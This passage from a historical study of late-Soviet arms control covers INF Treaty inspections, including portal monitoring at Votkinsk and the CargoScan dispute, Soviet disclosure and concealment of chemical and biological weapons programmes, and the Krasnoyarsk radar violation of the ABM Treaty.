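Ordinary bargaining explains part of the episode. A severe inspection package made the 100 remaining warheads more troublesome for Moscow to keep, and the Americans offered to relax the package if Moscow gave the warheads up. When Gorbachev did so, the Americans relaxed the package within five weeks. But bargaining does not explain why officials ranked their own agencies' objections above the Soviet concession. In December, Nitze said that only inspections anytime and anywhere could offer any hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was "not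 in our own interests". According to the agency's history, Washington weighed the benefits of suspect-site visits against Soviet access to sensitive or private American facilities, and decided against the visits.

These documents suggest that some officials meant the demand and that their colleagues had not thought it through. A planned bluff looks less likely. The effect on Moscow was much the same either way, because it had moved a long way towards accepting a demand that Washington no longer wanted. By December the two sides had partly swapped positions. When Akhromeyev offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber under a treaty on long-range weapons, Nitze answered, "We cannot agree to that."

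American pressure mattered, since Moscow would hardly have drafted inspection rules for missile factories if Washington had not asked for them. But it cannot explain why Soviet negotiators kept asking for more inspection than the Americans did. They may have expected a refusal and wanted credit for openness. Gorbachev may also have been willing by then to accept inspections that the American agencies would not.

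The Americans who objected to inspections anywhere feared spying, as Soviet officials had since the 1940s. Reagan accepted most of their case, whereas Gorbachev had overruled his marshals at Stockholm. Because the United States withdrew its demand, Gorbachev never had to order the General Staff and the KGB to open whatever site the Americans chose. That would have been harder than overruling the marshals, and nobody knows whether he could have made the two institutions obey.

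## The INF Treaty inspections: what Moscow gave up in practice

Although Washington had dropped its demand for the right to inspect anywhere, the treaty that Gorbachev and Reagan signed in December 1987 opened far more of the Soviet military than the Stockholm agreement had. Harahan counts 130 Soviet missile sites open to inspection, including some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, against 31 American ones. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* gives 133 and 34. Soviet officials had said since the 1940s that inspectors would come to spy. American inspectors began entering Soviet missile bases on 1 July 1988, so it is possible to check how much they could learn.

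### What the treaty banned

The two sides had 18 months to destroy the banned missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres and three years to destroy those with longer ranges, up to 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers. In January 1988 Reagan told the Pentagon to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency, which ran the American inspections and escorted the Soviet inspectors. The table gives the numbers destroyed, from the agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

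| Soviet missile | Destroyed | American missile | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-12 | 718 | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 |
| SS-20 | 654 | Pershing II | 234 |
| SS-23 (Oka) | 239 | Pershing IA | 169 |
| SS-4 | 149 | | |
| SSC-X-4 (cruise missile) | 80 | | |
| SS-5 | 6 | | |
| **Total** | **1,846** | **Total** | **846** |

The treaty did not require the destruction of nuclear warheads. Crews removed them, along with the guidance equipment, before a missile reached the destruction site, and inspectors had no right to count or examine the warheads. This kept the design of Soviet warheads, one of the country's most sensitive secrets, from the Americans.

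Before any inspector arrived, each government had to declare its missiles and where they were based. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces the lists, which give each missile base's coordinates to the second, its boundaries, and its number of missiles and launchers. The entry for Postavy, in what is now Belarus, shows nine SS-20s and nine launchers. Moscow also had to update its lists of nuclear missiles every six months, although a year earlier, at Stockholm, it had refused to tell other governments the size and location of its army units.

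### The five types of inspection

| Type | What inspectors checked | When | Limits | American / Soviet and Russian inspections by June 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Declared numbers of missiles and equipment | 1 July to 29 August 1988 | 10 inspectors, 24 hours | 117 / 34 |
| Elimination | Destruction of missiles and launchers | Mainly until mid-1991 | 20 inspectors | 137 / 109 |
| Close-out | That a base had stopped all work with banned missiles | Within 60 days of its scheduled closure | 10 inspectors, 24 hours | 100 / 27 |
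| Quota | Declared and former sites, at short notice | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five, then 10 for five | 10 inspectors, 24 hours | 105 / 105 |
| Portal monitoring | Large shipments leaving one missile plant | Up to 13 years | 30 residents, outside the plant | Continuous |

Inspectors could go only to the sites on the lists, and the treaty gave them no right to enter missile factories. At the listed sites they could enter any building, container or vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, but they normally examined missiles only from the outside. Their hosts checked the inspectors' equipment on arrival and took photographs for them, using a camera that printed a copy for each side.

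The quota inspections gave the host the least time to hide anything. The inspecting side announced a visit at least 16 hours before its team landed but named the site only after the team arrived. Once the site was named, the host had one hour to stop any missile from leaving it and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Each side could make 185 of these visits over 13 years. By June 1994 each had made 105, the most the treaty allowed by then.

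The inspections were a heavier burden for Moscow than for Washington. By June 1994 the Americans had made 459 inspections and Moscow's side 275, not counting the permanent teams at the factory gates. The Americans made more largely because the Soviet Union had about four times as many sites to inspect. The treaty lasted until 2019, but all inspection rights ended on 31 May 2001, according to *INF Treaty*, a guide by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group.

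The baseline inspections brought an early argument over secrecy. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave as the agency's director after the first year, Lajoie recalled Soviet officers saying that they never took the SS-20 out of its climate-controlled canister because it became so unstable outside. Eventually they took one out, separated its two stages, and let the Americans measure and weigh them with American instruments. The officers may have been honestly worried about the missile's stability, or they may have been trying to protect its design.

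In August 1988 Lajoie was at Kapustin Yar, a missile test range near Volgograd, when a rainstorm interrupted the inspection of an SS-20. Several of his inspectors stepped inside the missile's canister to keep dry. Four years earlier, as an army attaché in Moscow, he would have been in serious trouble for coming within 100 miles of the range.

### Why Votkinsk needed a gate

Visits to bases could show that the declared missiles had gone, but not that Soviet factories had stopped making more. At Votkinsk this was a real difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's history, sets out the reasons:

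1. The plant had assembled the banned SS-12 and SS-23 as well as the SS-20, and it was still assembling the permitted SS-25.
2. Besides having similar first stages, the SS-20 and SS-25 travelled in similar canisters and similar railcars.
3. The treaty let a permitted missile have one stage that resembled a stage of a banned missile, as long as the two were not interchangeable. Without this exception, Moscow would have had to redesign the SS-25 or stop making it.
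4. Inspectors therefore had to look for the difference further up the missile. The SS-20 had two stages, and its second was 2.87 metres long. The SS-25 had three, and its second was 3.07 metres long.

The Americans had to measure a difference of 20 centimetres inside a closed canister. Lajoie doubted that Moscow would try to smuggle missiles out of the one Soviet factory with 30 Americans at its gate, though he could say so partly because they were there.

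The inspection protocol, available from the Federation of American Scientists, required every large shipment to leave the plant through one portal. The plant could have two other exits, monitored by sensors, and inspectors could patrol the fence. Before a large shipment reached the portal, the plant declared whether it contained a missile. The inspectors weighed and measured the vehicle and let it leave if it was too small or too light to carry an SS-20. If it held a missile, they measured the canister and could make an image of its contents.

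The inspectors could also have a canister opened eight times a year, though the missile had to stay inside while they measured its stages. If the plant had shipped 50 missiles a year and the inspectors had opened eight canisters at random, they would have had a 16 per cent chance of finding a single hidden SS-20, about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one of five, and about an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten. The openings could discourage Moscow from rebuilding its SS-20 force, but they could not rule out a few extra missiles, so Washington wanted every railcar X-rayed.

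By September 1988, 23 of the American residents worked for a contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company. They included engineers, linguists and cooks, and a few military officers were in charge. The United States paid for their stay. They could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant, but only for leisure and with Soviet permission.

Phyllis Sanders, the team's nurse from February 1991, wrote in a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists that the team lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask a full day ahead to go out, were often refused, and always had an escort. These rules did not stop the inspectors from checking missiles, but limited what else they could see of a city that had been closed to foreigners.

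### The Soviet team in Utah

The treaty also let Soviet inspectors monitor the gate of an American plant, but the site was much less interesting. The United States was not building any missile that resembled a banned one, so the inspectors went to a former production site, Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II from 1982 to 1987.

The plant still did other work, and 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet inspectors had no monitoring equipment in operation for more than a year, so they used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to look for anything longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. They lived in apartments in a nearby suburb and gave talks to local clubs, but they could not visit private homes.

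Moscow learned little about current American missiles from inspecting Magna, Utah, whereas Votkinsk was assembling one of the newest Soviet missiles. Magna still gave Moscow leverage. The American commanders at Votkinsk found that Soviet officials often brought up the treatment of their team in Utah, and flew to Magna to check on it.

### The CargoScan dispute

The American X-ray machine, CargoScan, was the last part of the system to start operating. Soviet negotiators had proposed imaging devices for the gate during the Geneva talks, but Soviet officials then had to approve the machine's technical documents and the way the Americans would use it, and have buildings put up for it. The two governments agreed on its use in a memorandum of 21 December 1989, nearly 18 months after the Americans arrived at the gate.

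In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready. Soviet officials disagreed and raised questions about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. In *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (Moscow Times, 2015), Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls that the Soviet side worried about the effect of the X-rays on the missile's solid fuel and about the design details they might reveal. The question about tape fits the second worry, since American specialists could keep studying a stored image of an SS-25 after the missile had left.

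On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The inspectors measured it by hand, and the American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked for a scan, but the Soviet officials refused. The two sides agreed to leave the railcar in an inspection building inside the American compound while their governments argued. Lifflander writes that the Soviet guards put their rifles on the floor while everyone threw a toy football around.

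On the evening of 9 March, Soviet officials announced that they were taking the railcar away and that others would leave without a scan. Peterson declared that the United States had lost its rights under the treaty and asked them to open the canister. They did, and the inspectors used a flashlight to see three stages inside, the number an SS-25 should have. Two more railcars carrying missiles left that day after the inspectors had checked them by hand.

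US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. Both governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days changing the procedures to meet the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the December agreement. By the end of March the Americans were scanning the railcars. Lifflander says that Washington classed the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

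The Soviet side was impatient partly because of secrecy and partly because the Defence Ministry fined the plant for late deliveries. Soviet officials told the Americans that the bill had reached $27,000 and asked, half in jest, whether they would help to pay it. The Soviet side let the Americans look into the canister when they asked. It objected only to a permanent record of the missile's interior, and dropped that objection once it had agreed on the terms.

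### What each side learned beyond the treaty's purpose

The Americans at Votkinsk were checking whether the plant was still making SS-20s, but they also learned about the SS-25. The protocol required them to report every month how many vehicles had left with a missile, so Washington knew how many SS-25s the plant was shipping, even though the inspectors were kept outside the factory. They also learned the dimensions of the missile's stages. Lajoie described this as "poking around a Soviet ICBM" to check a treaty on shorter-range missiles.

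Moscow was converting some SS-20 bases to house the SS-25, so American negotiators worried that SS-20s might be hidden there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the solution, which was to tell the missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so their neutron patterns differed.

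In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both missiles at two Soviet bases to get a standard for comparison. At a converted base, inspectors then took readings outside each canister. If a reading differed from the standard by more than 50 per cent, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

Up to six times a year, the Americans could also ask Moscow to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at one SS-25 base and move the missiles into the open, where satellites could see them. Soviet crews had six hours to comply and had to leave the missiles there until twelve hours after the request. The United States had no road-mobile intercontinental missiles, so in practice only Moscow had to do this. The right was due to expire after three years, or sooner if a treaty on long-range weapons took effect.

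Moscow also volunteered some information. The treaty let each side destroy up to 100 of its longer-range missiles by firing them, and the Soviet Union fired 72 SS-20s. Lajoie said that every one launched on time. The Americans learned how reliable the missile was, but Soviet officers probably did not mind, because it had performed well.

Soviet officers in turn inspected American missile bases in five West European countries. Their chief, Major General Vladimir Medvedev, said that most of the inspectors were missile specialists with long service, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The American declarations showed 120 Pershing IIs at bases in West Germany, including reserves, instead of the 108 in the official plan. Richter notes that the figures worried some members of the West German government in 1987.

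Each government could use what its inspectors learned as it liked. The protocol barred them from disclosing it without that government's permission, but did not stop the government from passing it to its intelligence agencies. Lajoie and the first two officers to command the team at Votkinsk had all been military attachés in Moscow, a post that involves watching the host's armed forces.

It is hard to say how much the Americans gained, because Harahan's history went through a government review before publication and is unlikely to contain intelligence secrets. But most of what the treaty revealed about the SS-25 would not have helped an attacker find one after it had left its base. The open roofs were the closest thing to a military risk, and they exposed one base at a time for a few hours.

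### Did Soviet officers think the price was high?

Soviet officials were polite about the inspections in public. In June 1989 the Americans at Votkinsk held a party to open their new buildings. Medvedev, who had served on the General Staff, told the guests that two years earlier few people would have thought such a thing possible, and the plant's director said that the two governments were present at his gate "in miniature". People often say such things at parties, so the remarks are weak evidence of what the two men thought about the inspections.

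The Soviet officers' objections are better evidence. They objected to taking the SS-20 out of its canister and to scanning the SS-25, both of which could have shown the Americans how a missile was built. They gave way both times, though they first won changes to the procedure for the SS-25. They did not refuse inspection itself in either case.

The two teams also had closer contact than the rules for the American compound suggest. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that the Defence Ministry hired young women with language degrees to work with the mostly male American team, and that at least half a dozen marriages followed.

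Soviet officers complained much more about the weapons they lost than about the inspections. The officers who met to air grievances in December 1987 apparently said nothing about inspectors, and the later Soviet controversy over the treaty concerned the Oka missile. In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, then Russia's defence minister, told parliament that giving up the SS-20 had left the country much weaker. These complaints suggest that many officers saw the loss of weapons as serious but could accept the inspections.

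### Which explanations the cost supports

The falling value of secrecy explains well why Moscow accepted inspections of its missile bases. The Americans already had photographs of Soviet missile sites, the SS-20s were due to be destroyed, and the rules kept inspectors away from warheads and factory floors. Moscow had helped write those rules, so in 1987 it had good reason to expect the inspections to do little harm.

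Votkinsk fits this explanation less well, because satellites could not measure a missile inside a canister or count missiles in closed railcars. Moscow gave up real secrets there about a missile it meant to keep, and learned little from Magna in exchange. A better explanation is that accepting inspections at the plant gate allowed Moscow to have the treaty and keep the SS-25.

Economic pressure may explain why Moscow wanted the treaty, but saving money was probably not its main aim at Votkinsk, because ending SS-25 production would have saved more than continuing it under monitoring. Monitoring at the plant gate was, however, a cheaper way to keep the missile than a costly redesign.

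Moscow's concessions were modest in practice, which weakens the strongest claim for new thinking, that only a leader who believed in mutual security could have accepted such terms. A suspicious government could have accepted most of them as a fair bargain. New thinking may still explain why Gorbachev was willing to find out how much the Soviet Union would lose by allowing inspections, when his predecessors had assumed the worst and refused.

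The inspections give only limited support to the view that new people explain the Soviet change of policy. Medvedev came from the General Staff, and the Defence Ministry ran the Soviet side of the inspections, so the old institutions could do the work once the leadership had decided on it. Baker's ability to protest to Shevardnadze probably helped during the CargoScan dispute, but the experts settled it by answering the Soviet objections.

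Learning from experience cannot explain why the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987, because nobody had yet tried inspections of this kind. It is a more convincing explanation of what came afterwards. According to Harahan, the START negotiators in Geneva studied the INF inspections closely. By July 1991 Americans had been monitoring the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant for three years, and Soviet officials agreed under START that the monitoring there would continue.

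## Chemical weapons: how far the openness went

Under the INF Treaty, Moscow kept inspectors away from warheads and factory floors, and these limits were written into the treaty. With chemical weapons, Soviet officials claimed to be showing everything, but scientists and defectors later described what the officials had left out.

The Soviet government first acknowledged owning chemical weapons in April 1987, when Gorbachev announced in Prague that the country had stopped making them. Fedorov (1994) notes in *Chemical Weapons in Russia* that an official pamphlet on the army's chemical troops went to press the same month without mentioning the weapons.

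Soviet negotiators in Geneva had been making concessions for longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987) reports that they accepted international inspection of the elimination of weapons plants in January 1986, of the chemical industry that November, and of declared stockpiles in February 1987. On 6 August 1987, the day Shevardnadze accepted challenge inspections, the Soviet side invited the other delegations to Shikhany, the army's main chemical testing ground.

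### Two days at Shikhany

*Information on the Presentation at the Shikhany Military Facility* (1987), a Soviet working paper for the Conference on Disarmament, reports that more than 130 people from 45 states attended on 3 and 4 October, with 56 journalists, 20 of them foreign. Visitors could film and take photographs along the whole route.

The hosts displayed 19 munitions: ten types of artillery shell and rocket, six aerial bombs and spray tanks, two missile warheads and a hand grenade. They gave each one's weight, type of fuse and chemical filling. On the second day a crew used mobile army equipment to destroy a 250-kilogram bomb filled with the nerve agent sarin. The crew opened the casing, drew the sarin into a reactor to break it down, then decomposed the products with heat. Soviet specialists also explained how to check that none of the agent was left, a check that inspectors would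 need to make under any treaty.

Some guests were unimpressed. NZPA-AFP's *Display of Soviet chemical weapons* quotes a Western military expert as saying, "Welcome to the archaeological museum." Others thought that at least three agents were missing, including cyanide and phosgene. One remarked that if the display was complete, Soviet researchers had made no progress in thirty years.

Lieutenant General Anatoly Kuntsevich, a leading Defence Ministry expert, replied that Moscow had destroyed its cyanide weapons without announcing it. He said the Soviet Union had developed its chemical agents in response to Western ones, "and we do not have any other types". Major General Robert Razuvanov, who commanded the site, was more careful. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Put Chemical Arms on Display* quotes him as saying the visitors were seeing "practically all types".

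Razuvanov also wrongly told the visitors that they were the first foreigners to enter Shikhany. Until 1933, German officers had directed chemical weapons work there that the Treaty of Versailles prevented them from doing at home.

Kuntsevich said his country had issued the invitation because negotiators in Geneva had complained that it was hiding something, and secrecy was getting in the way of an agreement. Richard Butler, the Australian ambassador to the talks, thought Moscow was giving up its chemical weapons largely because they were becoming obsolete. In November a Soviet delegation paid a return visit to the American chemical weapons depot at Tooele, Utah.

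### How large was the stockpile?

On 26 December 1987 the Soviet Foreign Ministry gave a total for the country's chemical weapons stockpile for the first time. It said the Soviet Union had no more than 50,000 tons of chemical agent, about the same as the United States, and demanded an end to the "deception" of higher Western figures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*.

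The higher figures soon came down. The Los Angeles Times' *Accord Reducing Chemical Arms to Be Signed Today* reported in June 1990 that the Pentagon's estimate was 75,000 tons. The table combines these reports with figures from Leitenberg (2019), in *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program*, and NTI's *Russia Chemical Overview*.

| Who made the estimate | When | Tons | Reported by |
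|---|---|---|---|
| American government | 1960s to mid-1980s | about 400,000 | Leitenberg |
| British government | 1960s to mid-1980s | about 300,000 | Leitenberg |
| Western estimates that Moscow rejected | December 1987 | 250,000 to 700,000 | Los Angeles Times |
| Soviet Foreign Ministry | December 1987 | no more than 50,000 | Los Angeles Times |
| Pentagon | June 1990 | 75,000 | Los Angeles Times |
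| Soviet officials, in private | June 1990 | about 40,000 | Los Angeles Times |
| Soviet scientists and American intelligence | 1990s | 50,000 to 70,000 | NTI |
| Russia, in its formal declaration | 1990s | about 40,000 | Leitenberg |

The earlier Western estimates were probably much too high, and Soviet secrecy had helped to inflate them. Leitenberg, an arms control researcher at the University of Maryland, suggests the stockpile may also have shrunk. He writes that in 1987 Gorbachev reportedly ordered the army to gather its chemical weapons at seven sites and to bury some or dump them at sea, to bring the total closer to the American one. Fedorov, a chemist who campaigned for the Russian state to find and clean up old burial sites, thinks the Soviet Union produced many times the declared stockpile in all.

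If Gorbachev did give this order, it broke no treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, let states destroy weapons unobserved before that date. But Moscow would then have arranged the Soviet figure for the negotiations.

### The Wyoming memorandum and the 1990 agreement

Without inspectors, the Americans had no way to test the Soviet figure. On 23 September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Shevardnadze and James Baker signed a memorandum to exchange data and check it through visits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), the United States had wanted such an arrangement since 1984 to prepare for a global ban.

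In the first phase the two governments told each other their stockpile totals, types of agent, and storage and production sites. Moscow declared large production complexes in four cities, but in May 1990 it had not yet disclosed the locations of 2 per cent of its stockpile. It was willing to do so if the two countries agreed to keep updating their data. Each side visited the other's declared sites between June and August 1990.

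Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed a further agreement in Washington on 1 June 1990. Each country would stop producing chemical weapons, begin destroying them by the end of 1992 and have no more than 5,000 tons left by the end of 2002. Inspectors and instruments would monitor the destruction. Once a global convention was in force, both countries would reduce their stocks to 500 tons, which the Americans wanted to keep until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. Charles Flowerree, a former American negotiator, told the Los Angeles Times that Moscow had accepted this remaining stock in exchange for an end to American production.

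The inspectors could measure how much each side destroyed, but they had to rely on that side's own figure for how much it had started with. A government that had understated its stockpile could keep the undeclared weapons.

The Soviet definition of production was also loose. In its directives of 16 May, the CPSU Politburo (1990) told Soviet negotiators to count as production only an output of more than 10 tons of agent a year. The threshold may have been meant only to allow the small quantities that any ban must permit for testing gas masks and antidotes, but a programme to develop a new agent could also have stayed below it.

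The agreement never took effect. Negotiators had not finished the monitoring rules when the two presidents signed it, whereas the INF Treaty had come with a full inspection protocol. Moscow also had nowhere to destroy its weapons. It had built one destruction plant, at Chapayevsk on the Volga, but according to the Jamestown Foundation local protesters forced the Defence Ministry to abandon plans to use it in 1990. Glasnost had made such protests possible, but the protesters still had little information. Fedorov found that in 1990 Soviet publications still described the effects of mustard gas "according to foreign data".

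Khripunov and Parshall (1999) report in *US Assistance to Russian Chemical Weapons Destruction* that after the Soviet collapse the Russian military took charge of the subject, sent data late and did little to bring the agreement into force. When Russia joined the global convention, its officials said the bilateral agreements had lost much of their relevance. Khripunov had helped negotiate Soviet arms control agreements, so he had little reason to exaggerate the obstruction. Russia was also short of money, and according to NTI its first destruction plant did not open until 2002.

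The second phase of the Wyoming exchange took place in 1994. The CIA concluded that Russia had not declared all its chemical weapons sites and had refused inspectors access to some facilities.

### The new nerve agents

The visitors who suspected that something was missing at Shikhany were right, although they had the wrong agents in mind. In May 1971 the Soviet leadership had approved a secret programme, code-named Foliant, to develop a more powerful generation of nerve agents, some of which later became known as Novichok ("newcomer"). A decree of March 1983 ordered binary versions, in which two less dangerous chemicals combine to form the agent. According to Leitenberg, who draws on a published history, one aim was to get round inspections under a future treaty.

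The hosts at Shikhany knew about this work. Colonel General Vladimir Pikalov, who commanded the chemical troops and welcomed the visitors, had received a State Prize for Foliant in 1981, according to Fedorov's list of awards. Kuntsevich, who said there were no other types, shared a Lenin Prize for binary weapons in 1991.

The secret work continued during the negotiations. On 6 October 1989, two weeks after Shevardnadze signed the Wyoming memorandum, the Central Committee and the government issued a new decree on developing binary weapons. Fedorov also reports that a testing ground near Nukus, in Uzbekistan, became much more important after foreigners had seen Shikhany. If he is right, opening Shikhany encouraged the army to move sensitive work to Nukus.

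The public learned of the programme from Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on it. He published an article in autumn 1991 and another, with Fedorov, in September 1992. The Russian authorities prosecuted him, and according to *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016) Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a secret, retroactive decree that made his disclosures a crime. As Mirzayanov's co-author, Fedorov was a party to the dispute, but Russian officials confirmed the main point in talks with the Americans in 1994, when they admitted developing the agents and described the work as legitimate.

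Soviet officials could defend their work on new chemical agents. It broke no treaty, because the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their development. The United States had also begun producing binary weapons in December 1987. But the officials lied to the diplomats they had invited to Shikhany to build trust.

### The biological programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing or producing such weapons but provided for no inspections. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Moscow signed the convention a few months after approving a large expansion of the programme. The programme used 40 to 50 facilities, some of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Western governments had been suspicious since 1979,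 when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described the programme. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, traces Moscow's response through papers that Vitaly Kataev of the Central Committee staff collected.

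On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft that proposed a small concession, in which Moscow would tell the West it was investigating the Sverdlovsk outbreak and exchange some information with the Americans. Five days later Yazov, the defence minister, objected that there had been no accident at the military site, and that an exchange would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister who had helped present the Shikhany visit to the press in 1987, withdrew the wording. Two Central Committee officials, one of them Kataev, complained that Karpov had had "no right to disclose" such information.

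On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. On 15 May Zaikov, who oversaw the defence industry, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. The same day Zaikov, Yazov, Shevardnadze and three others signed a note proposing directives for the coming talks with James Baker. Under these directives, Soviet negotiators were to work towards removing Western concerns about biological weapons "as far as possible" before September 1991.

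Officials met in Zaikov's office at the end of July to draft Shevardnadze's reply to the Americans. *Biological weapons*, a translation of his speaking notes, states "We have no biological weapons" and offers visits to any biological facility the Americans had named, as well as places there for American scientists. The offer was generous compared with earlier Soviet proposals, but the denial was a lie. When Western experts made the first visits in January 1991, their hosts were still concealing the purpose of the work, but the experts left more suspicious than they had arrived. In April 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme and ordered its closure.

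### Did Gorbachev know?

Hoffman thinks Gorbachev's role before May 1990 is unclear, but that he learned at least some details from Zaikov's letter. Leitenberg, however, says the Politburo papers prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive programme, which he repeatedly denied to Bush, Thatcher and James Baker. According to the same papers, discussion of the subject began in November 1986, under the heading "Special Problems". The proposal then was to destroy the stored weapons and keep the rest of the programme.

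Both writers also conclude that officials misled Gorbachev, so he could have known that the programme existed without knowing its size or how much of it was still running. That might excuse some of what he said before May 1990, but not his later denials, because by then he had Zaikov's letter and the Western protest.

The evidence is thinner for the new nerve agents. The decree of October 1989 carried the authority of the Central Committee, which Gorbachev led, but the arms industry had previously got large programmes through that system with little scrutiny. Leitenberg writes that Gorbachev himself secretly awarded the 1991 Lenin Prize. If so, he at least knew by then that the work had succeeded.

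### Why the openness stopped where it did

Soviet officials showed the weapons they were ready to destroy and hid the ones they were still developing. The falling value of secrecy explains this well. Secrecy about the old munitions lost its value because Moscow no longer wanted them, and satellites had little to do with it.

Gorbachev could admit to owning chemical weapons because owning them was legal. Admitting to the biological programme would have meant confessing that the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1975. He would have had to do so while he needed Western leaders to trust him over Germany and arms control.

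New thinking explains the Shikhany visit and the Wyoming exchange, which reassured other governments without eliminating any weapons. It explains the biological programme less well. According to Leitenberg, the weapons could have reached Europe and China but not the continental United States apart from Alaska, so they threatened the neighbours Gorbachev most wanted to reassure. He could have closed the programme quietly without admitting to anything. By 1990 he was losing control of the country and relying on hard-liners, but that does not explain why he left most of the programme running in the late 1980s, when he was overruling his marshals on other matters.

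Kuntsevich said that Shikhany was opened because complaints in Geneva had shown the harm secrecy did, which supports the learning explanation. The lesson was applied only within limits, much as Gorbachev's openness after Chernobyl had excluded military matters. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried to apply the lesson to Sverdlovsk and failed within a week.

Economic pressure explains little here. Leitenberg estimates that destroying the chemical stockpile eventually cost about $10 billion, so the 1990 agreement would not save money early on, though the Americans did offer to share their technology. The leadership also ordered more work on binary weapons in October 1989, when the state's finances were already collapsing.

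The biological papers are also evidence that new people were not enough. Shevardnadze, the reformer who had replaced Gromyko, gave the Americans the false answer, and Yazov, whom Gorbachev had appointed, blocked the more honest one. At Stockholm the Foreign Ministry had prevailed over the General Staff because Gorbachev backed it. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry gave way to the Defence Ministry in a day, and the published papers contain no sign that Gorbachev intervened.

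## The Krasnoyarsk radar: from denial to admission

Soviet leaders kept denying the biological weapons programme after a defector had described it. They also spent six years denying the purpose of a huge radar that an American satellite had photographed near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Shevardnadze eventually told the Soviet parliament most of the truth about the radar. The case helps to show whether outside detection was enough to end a concealment or whether something also had to change in Moscow.

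### The rule and the reason for breaking it

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, which left each superpower open to the other's retaliation. Article VI(b) allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar deep inside the country could also track warheads towards their targets and direct interceptors to them, a task called battle management. Large radars took longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, so an illegal one would be an early sign that a government was preparing a nationwide system. In September 1988 Shultz described the rule to Shevardnadze as a sort of insurance policy, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The rule did not apply to radars for tracking objects in space.

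The Soviet warning network had a gap to the north-east. Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) dates the plan to fill it with a radar near Yeniseysk, north of Krasnoyarsk, to September 1979. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had harsh weather and nothing to support construction. *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon's essay for Arms Control Wonk, quotes Savel'yev and Detinov's account of the debate in Moscow. Defence Minister Ustinov and the General Staff swung the decision towards the inland site, mainly because it was cheaper. Officials planned to call it a space-tracking radar, which was partly true because it would also have tracked satellites.

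The radar brought little military gain. Podvig points out that the only American missiles able to exploit the gap in radar coverage were on submarines in the Pacific, and they were not suited to a disarming first strike. So in this case the wish to save money led Moscow to break a treaty and hide the violation.

### What the photographs proved

American analysts identified the radar in July 1983. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report from the following January, estimates the site's age from satellite photographs by comparing it with similar radars whose construction the analysts had watched. The transmitter was at the stage that one at Pechora had reached after two and a half years and one at Sary Shagan after two, so construction had probably begun in early 1981.

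The angle of the antennas showed that the radar was built for early warning. Both faces leaned back by 20 degrees, like those of the other Soviet early-warning radars, which watched for warheads coming over the horizon. Soviet satellite-tracking radars combined antennas at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to cover the whole sky. The site was 760 kilometres from the nearest border, and the radar faced north-east across Siberia, towards the gap in the warning network.

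The United States raised the matter that autumn in the Standing Consultative Commission, the private forum the treaty had created for such complaints. The Soviet delegation replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

Washington was right about the violation but often overstated the danger, publicly describing the installation as a future battle-management radar for missile defence. Bunn (1990), in *The Soviet ABM Program*, reports that the CIA thought it "not well designed" for that job. Its planned frequency was about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of that of modern battle-management radars, so it would have tracked warheads less accurately, and nuclear explosions could easily have blinded it. By June 1986 a secret CIA report had correctly concluded that the radar was meant to close the warning gap, and that Moscow had chosen the site to save money and to be near transport.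 The agency released this report only in 2000 (Hoffman 2010, *The Glasnost tours*).

### Kataev's note

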